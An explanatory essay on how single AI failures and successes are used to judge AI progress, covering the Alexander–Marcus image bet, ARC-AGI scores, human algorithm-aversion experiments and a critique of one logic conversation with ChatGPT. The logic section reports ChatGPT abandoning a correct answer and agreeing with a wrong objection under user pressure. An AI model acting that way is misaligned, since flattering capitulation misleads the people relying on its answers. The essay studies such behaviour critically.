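- a factory scene in oils, in which a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

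The best model available on 1 June 2025 would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

Three months after making the bet, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave Google's Imagen three out of five, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. His readers objected, and Chen had ten of his workers look at the images. According to Surge AI, only the cat clearly passed. The workers split five to five on whether a globe near the llama's rump was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

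Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% for yes, but the answer was no. When Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024, DALL·E 3 drew the cat correctly nine times out of ten and the farmer correctly twice, but never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

| Images from | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
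|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander, unofficially |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern confirmed the win |

Alexander writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try, though the rules allowed ten. Gwern, whom the two had chosen to settle any disagreement, ruled that Alexander had won.

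Anyone who said in 2022 that such systems could never draw a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms was wrong. Alexander first expected success within months, but it took three years. The forecasters who gave a 90% chance of success were also wrong about the timing, although they were right that the systems would improve.

### Had the model mastered compositionality?

Marcus conceded the bet but disputed Alexander's conclusion from it. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he accused Alexander of defending a modest claim, that AI could now draw certain scenes, and then celebrating a much larger one, that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures of similar scenes.

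Marcus then asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. But it succeeded when asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That request wasn't one of the five prompts, so memorising them can't explain everything the model had learned.

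Alexander had also reported that ChatGPT 4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline and, on its shoulder, a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person who hears a long request once and can't keep all of it in mind. He predicted that the problem would go away once AI could plan a picture, draw part of it and check it against the prompt.

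A larger test came out in October 2026. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) note that scores on an older test of simple compositions had risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. They therefore wrote 801 much harder prompts whose requirements a grader could check. One prompt was for a compass on a boat, with the needle pointing at the setting sun, and another was for 23 dice showing a total of 131. An automated grader passed an image only if it met every requirement.

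| System | Prompts passed in full |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1, the model behind ChatGPT 4o's pictures | 5.2% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google), the best image model | 23.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, after GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts | 33.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 40.5% |

Marcus was right that the winner of the bet hadn't mastered compositionality. But each new model in OpenAI's series did better on previously unpublished prompts, so the improvement wasn't confined to famous examples. Hu, Bell and Zheng looked for hard requests, so the low scores don't show how often these models fail at ordinary ones. They also report no scores for people, and many illustrators would lose count of the dice too.

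The gain from rewriting the prompts fits Alexander's guess that part of the trouble was planning. Marcus could fairly cite the last row in his favor, because a language model that writes a program and has a computer run it looks rather like the hybrid he had recommended.

### From 3% to 92.5%

ARC-AGI-2 gives a clearer record of a failure that later models overcame. In its puzzles, the solver works out rules from a few examples. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, while the average person scored 60%. Bouchard (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called this clear evidence that the leading models fell far short of human-level general intelligence. That was a reasonable judgement about the models of the day. Bouchard also expected models to be only "somewhat better" in two years, and thought the best score might well still be under 60% at the start of 2026.

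A reader reported 54% that January, but ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, 14 months after the post, and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. Slow progress up to 2025 was a poor guide to the next year.

Scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, also rose, and faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95% in early September, though not with the standard harness.

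Some of the apparent progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from different settings rather than a new model. The standard harness deleted the oldest messages once a game's record passed 175,000 characters, so a model lost what it had seen early on. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material. Anyone who compares an old failure with a new success should therefore check that the settings are the same.

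Training could also explain part of a rising score. Developers can prepare a model for a test without seeing the test's own puzzles, by generating thousands of similar ones for it to train on. In a passage that Bouchard quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes companies doing this and calls training on the test set "a new art form". A model trained that way does learn to solve such puzzles, but its score is weaker evidence of how it will handle a different kind.

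The record refutes the claim that no later model would do well on ARC-AGI-2. It doesn't refute Marcus's claim that scale alone won't be enough, because developers had trained the models of 2026 to reason at length before answering, in addition to making them larger than GPT-3.

### Failures that don't go away

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws a different lesson from the same years, writing in The Yale Review that models' "puzzling, unhumanlike failures" have not gone away as the systems have progressed. In people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar ones, but a model may solve advanced mathematics and then fail a problem for schoolchildren. In her example, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, since small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found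 that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested perform substantially worse.

Mitchell thinks the models fail because of how they learn. They predict text, whereas people explore the world and care about what happens to them. She also points out that optimists have extrapolated badly. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists.

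Mitchell's claim about persistence is compatible with Alexander's record because Alexander followed particular errors, most of which disappeared, while Mitchell refers to a broad class of errors. Such a class persists as long as new examples keep appearing, even if they become much rarer. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searched automatically for weaknesses in eight models, found that whole categories of error had disappeared in newer models and that the remaining failures were in increasingly specialised scientific topics. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) found that invented facts and sensitivity to wording recur in every generation, although OpenAI reports lower rates of invention for GPT-5.

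Critics who drop each example once a model gets it right, then search until they find another of the same kind, will always have a current failure to show, however low the error rate. Somebody who looks only at the newest viral mistake will therefore miss any progress. Developers cause the opposite distortion when they train on published failures. Models then improve faster on the known examples than in the general ability, so somebody who looks only at famous old prompts will overrate progress.

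A study avoids the critics' distortion if it gives newer models the same prompts, as *LatentMD* (2026) did. It asked models to wrap their answers in a block in Markdown, a simple way of formatting text. A row of three backticks usually marks the start and end of a block. If the text inside also contains such a row, the block ends too early unless the outer rows are longer. The first nine models got the boundary wrong 95.5% of the time. In July 2026 the researchers gave the same prompts to seven newer models, and six of them failed between 96% and 99.7% of the time. All 16 models handled nesting without error in JSON, another common format.

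This failure persisted almost unchanged from one generation of models to the next, which is stronger evidence of persistence than a series of different mistakes would be. But it may have persisted only because no developer had tried to fix it. The newer models failed at most 16.7% of the time on prompts that resembled ordinary requests, so developers had little reason to notice the problem.

### What would support "never"?

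A mathematical proof would be the best support for a claim that an approach cannot succeed. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a limit on transformers that covers every model of the design they analysed, including ones nobody has built, but it applies only to a single pass through the model.

Most claims that AI systems can't do something in principle rest on evidence weaker than a proof. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025) argue that the design of image models is fundamentally unsuited to negation, counting and spatial relations, and that scaling can't fix this. They base the argument on a survey of benchmarks and methods. A year later, in *GenOlympiad*, GPT-Image-2.5 passed 13.2% of the prompts about quantity and precision, compared with 2.7% for GPT-Image-1. The newer model's score is still poor, but one wouldn't expect that improvement if the barrier were fixed.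 Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI achieved it by scaling or by changing the design, so the claim about scaling remains open.

Without a proof, researchers can test models of many sizes and see whether the failure rate falls. Marcus cited such a study in 2022. Its 442 contributors tested language models on a large collection of tasks and found that scores rose with size on some tasks but not on others. They concluded that progress on the others would need "new approaches, rather than scale alone". This is far better evidence than a list of one model's errors. But it covers only the sizes and designs tested, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still below 1% shortly before they rose sharply.

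Predictions that people commit to are harder to explain away afterwards. In 2022 Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example do better than a ten-year-old. After losing the argument over the five images, Marcus predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

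Nobody can check whether failures are "easy to find" until Marcus and Alexander agree on how many failures would count. They could have somebody else write 200 prompts now, keep them secret, and give them to the leading models and to a group of people in December 2027. They would also have to agree on whether a model may write code to draw the picture.

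## How do people use single failures in judging and arguing about AI?

Most people form an opinion of a chatbot from a handful of answers, sometimes only one, and guess how it would do on everything else. Psychologists and economists have tested such guesses in experiments and found that people often draw the wrong conclusion from a machine's mistake.

### Losing confidence in a machine that errs

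In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants played business school admissions officers. They used the application data of real former students to predict how well each had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

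Before choosing, some participants saw how well the model did on 15 students, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither. In the first study, of 361 participants, the model missed by an average of 23 percentiles in this practice round, while people missed by 27. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't.

The pattern recurred in three more studies. In two of them, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Of the people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Those people were still less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance.

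In the first study, people rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's results. When people saw only their own results, their confidence in themselves fell from 2.7 to 2.5, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and an error of 23 percentiles is large. Their mistake was switching to a worse forecaster. They also saw 10 or 15 imperfect predictions before choosing, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of one failure.

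Later work found limits to this result. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in people. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites another finding, that people don't turn away from an algorithm faster than from a human adviser if the algorithm can learn.

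### From one answer to the next

Those participants had to guess how a model would do on more of the same task, whereas chatbot users have to use a chatbot's performance on some tasks to guess how it will do on others, because they can't try it on everything they might ask.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and let people revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

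For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that did change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. On average, the model predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These are predictions rather than survey results, and the model was trained mostly on pairs chosen because they changed people's minds, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than the percentages themselves.

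The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change how well people expected the AI to do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

People also expected too much after a success. When a model correctly worked out who was playing where after some footballers swapped positions, people became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly. Llama-2 answered the first question correctly but got the nearly identical one wrong.

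Because of such errors, a better model can produce worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries both might give the first model only arithmetic problems, which it will always get right. She might trust the second with all three subjects, and if she asks about each equally often, it will be wrong a third of the time.

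Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. It scored worst for a user who requires 99% confidence, because people were too sure of it. But the scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so that ranking is weak evidence.

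An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most answers didn't change anyone's mind about how the AI would do on another question. People may expect related abilities to go together but see no relation between answering a question about a sitcom and doing arithmetic.

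### Why an easy mistake says more about a person

A teacher learns more about a pupil's ability from a wrong answer to 3 × 7 than from a wrong answer to a hard problem. Suppose strong pupils fail an easy problem 1% of the time and weak pupils 20%, so a failure is 20 times as likely from a weak pupil. On a hard problem, strong pupils might fail 60% of the time and weak pupils 90%, so a failure is only 1.5 times as likely from a weak pupil.

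This reasoning depends on people generally finding the same problems easy. Suppose a good model fails 10% of problems and a poor one 30%, however hard the problems are for people. A failure is then three times as likely from the poor model whether the problem was easy or hard, so a failure on an easy problem is no stronger evidence that the model is poor, even though it looks more embarrassing.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the reasoning about pupils to machines. They call this human projection, and they write the difficulty that a person attributes to a task for an AI as

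perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the person assumes that the AI finds hard exactly what people find hard.

The study used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, a pattern no human participant showed.

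The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated its performance on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones. Another 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. As the problems got harder, their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT.

Dreyfuss and Raux then revealed one result and asked participants for a new estimate on another problem. A failure on an easy problem lowered their estimates for ChatGPT by roughly 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. A success on a hard problem raised their estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. The same assumption therefore leads people to give too much weight to impressive successes as well as silly mistakes, and in this experiment it distorted their reading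 of successes more.

More experience didn't fully correct the assumption. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned problems to an AI or to humans and saw the result each time. Humans got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds of problem if it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% if the researchers presented it as a "black box".

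Dreyfuss and Raux also tested parents' reactions to Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They collected pairs of real answers that other parents had rated equally useless, but in each pair, one answer misunderstood the question in a much stranger way. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about where to install the seat is no help, but a person might misread the question that way, whereas a reply about the best brand of baby food is bizarre. Parents who saw the stranger errors lost more trust, and 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human errors.

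Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey was mostly accurate despite its strange errors. This shows that a good chatbot can make such errors, but they could still be evidence of lower quality. To find out, somebody would have to compare many chatbots and check whether those with stranger errors also make more errors overall. The mathematics results don't settle the matter for current models either, because they showed similar accuracy on easy and hard problems for only one old model, ChatGPT, on one kind of problem. If a newer model fails more often on problems that people find hard, a mistake on an easy problem is again more informative than a mistake on a hard one.

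*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a later laboratory experiment, cites this work and reports a separate effect called self-projection, in which people expect an AI to be like themselves.

### From one system to all of them

People also treat one system's failure as evidence about other systems. Michigan used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. Someone who reads about it may distrust a program that allocates disability benefits in another state, even though different people built that program for a different purpose.

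In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni and colleagues found that people were more ready to infer from one algorithm's failure that another algorithm would fail than to infer from one human official's failure that another official would. They also report that this may make people less likely to apply for public services.

One explanation for the effect is that people tend to see outsiders as all alike. In one survey, 300 people rated on a seven-point scale how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves. Humans averaged 5.3 and algorithms 1.9. Further studies supported the explanation, including one that drew participants' attention to the differences between AI systems.

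Longoni and colleagues think government systems are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies build some themselves and buy others from various contractors. Many chatbots, however, run on the same few models, and even rival models can share a weakness, such as the Markdown error that six of seven newer models made almost every time. It may therefore be reasonable to expect one chatbot to repeat another's failure if the two have the same model or similar training, but it is much less reasonable to expect the same failure from every program called AI.

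### One conversation about logic

Academics also generalise from single failures. In *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic*, JSO (2026) reports a conversation on 16 July 2026 with a paid version of ChatGPT about a simple argument: either there is nothing or there is something; it is not the case that there is nothing; therefore there is something. JSO counts three errors by ChatGPT and adds that such errors "remain pervasive across the current versions of generative AI".

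The third error is the clearest. An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. ChatGPT first called the argument sound, correctly. When JSO asked whether it was sure that both premises were true, it answered no and called the argument circular. When asked for a yes or no on whether the argument was sound, it answered no. After another question, it called the argument sound again. The questions had given it no new information, so at least one of its answers had to be wrong.

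The other two errors are debatable. ChatGPT had accepted the argument "provided P and Q are exact contradictories", where P is "there is nothing" and Q is "there is something". JSO counts this as a failure to recognise that P and Q are contradictories, but ChatGPT confirmed that they were as soon as JSO raised the point. ChatGPT also wrote "something exists" in a common way, as ∃x(x = x), which means that at least one thing is identical to itself. JSO objects that this formula is true by convention in ordinary logic, because logicians assume that there is at least one thing to talk about. But JSO concedes in a footnote that logicians disagree about whether to make that assumption.

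ChatGPT admitted all three errors, but its admissions are poor evidence. JSO told it that ∃x(x = x) was a law of identity and not a statement that something exists. That objection was wrong, because the law of identity says that *everything* is identical to itself, yet ChatGPT replied "Correct" before partly contradicting the objection. The exchange may be better evidence that ChatGPT gives way under pressure than that it can't do elementary logic. That would also be a serious fault, but it would need a different remedy.

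JSO worries that a reader without training in logic could have accepted several false claims. Sarkar argues that discussions of stupid AI answers usually depend on an imagined person like this, who asks the question in earnest and believes the reply. Here that person would probably have been fine, because ChatGPT's first answer about the argument was correct, and it reversed that answer only when JSO challenged it, which a trusting reader wouldn't have done.

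### Excuses for a counterexample

Someone who wants to defend a claim against an awkward case has a few standard replies, and both sides use them.

People sometimes reply that a failure was cherry-picked, as Google suggested in 2024 about the screenshots of its AI Overviews. In 2026 eWeek made a similar complaint about a success, OpenAI's announcement of ten mathematical results by its model Astra. The complaint is fair when somebody uses the example to suggest how often a system succeeds or fails, but it is irrelevant when one case is enough to refute the claim.

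Another response to a failure is to blame an old version of the model, as an OpenAI employee did after ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the Es in "seventeen". This response is fair if the claim is about the newest model, but not if the claim is about a product that customers still use.

Defenders of an AI system can also blame the question. Sarkar describes a chatbot that said 9.11 was higher than 9.9. Its defenders pointed out that version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and that 11 September comes after 9 September. But Sarkar reports that stating the context more precisely may not fix such answers, while small changes of wording that add no context often do, which counts against blaming the question.

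Sarkar also discusses the defence that a system only repeated bad material, as Google's overview did when it took its advice about glue from a joke. This defence may identify the cause correctly, but people who use a search engine expect it to distinguish recipes from jokes, so the answer is still a failure. Sarkar complains that all these defences excuse the model by blaming the user, who supposedly asked a meaningless question, had the wrong context in mind or searched a poor source.

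Some people respond to an AI failure by saying that people make mistakes too, as Scott Alexander did in 2025 when an image model got details of a long request wrong. The reply is fair if the claim compares AI with people, or if a critic assumes that anyone with the ability would pass. People also made mistakes on the altered theory-of-mind stories, which shows why it is worth testing people too. JSO's note contains a human mistake close to the confusion it criticises in ChatGPT. It correctly defines a sound argument as one that is valid and has true premises, but later says that soundness requires "justified true premises".

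The reply is weaker when the system is supposed to be more reliable than people, as a calculator is. It also doesn't account for scale, since a misunderstanding built into a popular model can affect everyone who asks it the same thing, not just the people whose cases one clerk handles.

### Barring monsters

A claim's defender can also change what the claim means. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this in a dialogue about a theorem on solids with flat faces, called polyhedra. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, the theorem says that

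V − E + F = 2

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One character in Lakatos's dialogue replies that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron but a monster. Lakatos used the term *monster-barring* for excluding a counterexample by changing the definition.

Lakatos accepted that definitions could change, but he preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that the counterexample breaks. A well-known proof of the theorem removes one face and stretches the rest flat. This works for a cube, but not for the hollow cube, whose surface is in two separate pieces. The proof therefore gives mathematicians a reason to restrict the theorem to solids whose surface can be flattened this way, and they can use the same restriction to identify other solids to exclude.

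The same standard works for claims about AI. When Apple's researchers reported that models failed on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, Alex Lawsen replied by counting a puzzle as solved if the model wrote a short program that prints the moves. This was reasonable if the original claim was that models know the method. But if the claim was that they can carry out long sequences of steps without a mistake, writing a program doesn't test that.

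Speakers can fairly retreat to a narrower claim if they admit they are doing so. Kevin Weil deleted his post about GPT-5's ten "solutions" to Erdős problems, which left only the narrower claim that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature. It would have been unfair to keep the post up and tell anyone who objected that "found solutions" had only ever meant finding papers.

Sceptics can also engage in monster-barring, by redefining an ability once a system appears to have it. Gary Marcus denied that an image model had mastered compositionality even after it passed Alexander's five prompts. His objection was fair because he had not agreed that those prompts would settle the question, and he offered new ones that the model failed. If he had agreed, his objection would have been monster-barring.

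A sceptic can also fairly reinterpret a success if she can show what the system was doing instead. Melanie Mitchell gives two examples in an essay in The Yale Review. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones, so it had probably seen the earlier problems. Another system classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did. In both cases the reinterpretation predicts when the system will fail, and anyone can check the prediction.

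Someone who says "It doesn't really understand" makes no such prediction unless they also say what real understanding would enable a system to do. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning's 2022 claim that a system trained on language alone will never "approximate human intelligence" has the same weakness, because they could dismiss any success as not close enough to human intelligence.

### Would the argument work in reverse?

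Some critics treat each failure as proof and each success as an anecdote, while some enthusiasts do the opposite. JSO draws a conclusion about current AI from one conversation (and unspecified experience), while acknowledging that ChatGPT never got the form of the argument wrong. An enthusiast could also publish one conversation in which ChatGPT discusses the argument flawlessly and conclude that current AI is reliable at logic. The AI researcher who saw a faint sign of general intelligence in one reply about a Russian news broadcast came close to generalizing from a single success in this way.

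A simple check is to imagine the opposite result. If a critic wouldn't accept one success as showing that a model is reliable, she shouldn't accept one failure as showing that it is unreliable. An enthusiast who says that a failure must be repeated before it counts should also require successes to be repeated.

But treating successes and failures differently can be fair when the wording of a claim requires it, as with "no AI can prove an open conjecture". A fair-minded person then treats them differently whichever side the result favours.

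Many people avoid the double standard. Mitchell credits AI systems with contributions to weather prediction and drug design in the same essay where she criticises their failures. She also quotes two statements by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI. In 2023 he argued that models learn about the world by predicting text, but he has since said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

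### What should a report of one failure contain?

Sarkar recommends that researchers stop using famous stupid answers to justify their work, because he thinks citing them alongside genuine failures makes the genuine ones easier to dismiss. This is good advice about joke examples, but a researcher who finds an unexpected error in ordinary use should still publish it, though how much others can learn from it depends on what she records.

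JSO's note is better than most screenshots because it includes the date and the transcript. The table shows what the note leaves out and what a fuller report might add.

| What to report | In JSO's note | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | 16 July 2026, "latest paid version of ChatGPT" | The exact model name and whether reasoning was on |
| Prompt and settings | A transcript | Any custom instructions, memory of earlier chats or tools |
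| Repeats | None | The same questions in at least 20 new conversations |
| Close variants | None | The same argument about rain, and the same challenge to a wrong answer |
| Human comparison | None | Logic students who answer the same questions |
| Claim under test | Generative AI's reliability in logic | A claim about one model, one task and one kind of challenge |

Repeating a conversation is harder than repeating a question, because JSO's later messages responded to what ChatGPT had just said. A tester would need a fixed script, such as asking whether the argument is sound and then whether the model is sure both premises are true. Even 20 runs would give only a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT reverses itself. If it did so in one of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

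Testing the variants would help find the cause. If ChatGPT also changed its answer when the argument was about rain, the strangeness of talking about nothing wouldn't be the cause. If it stuck to wrong answers as readily as it gave up right ones, deference to the user would be a poor explanation. The human comparison matters because the argument is confusing. Its second premise is equivalent to its conclusion, so a student might well call it circular when a teacher asks whether she is sure.

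A finished report could be very short. For example, a tester might report that a named model called the argument sound in all 20 conversations but withdrew the answer in 12 when asked if it was sure, while 5 of 20 logic students withdrew theirs. (These numbers are invented.) Nobody could fairly call that result cherry-picked, and a developer who thought the model had improved could run the same script on the next version.
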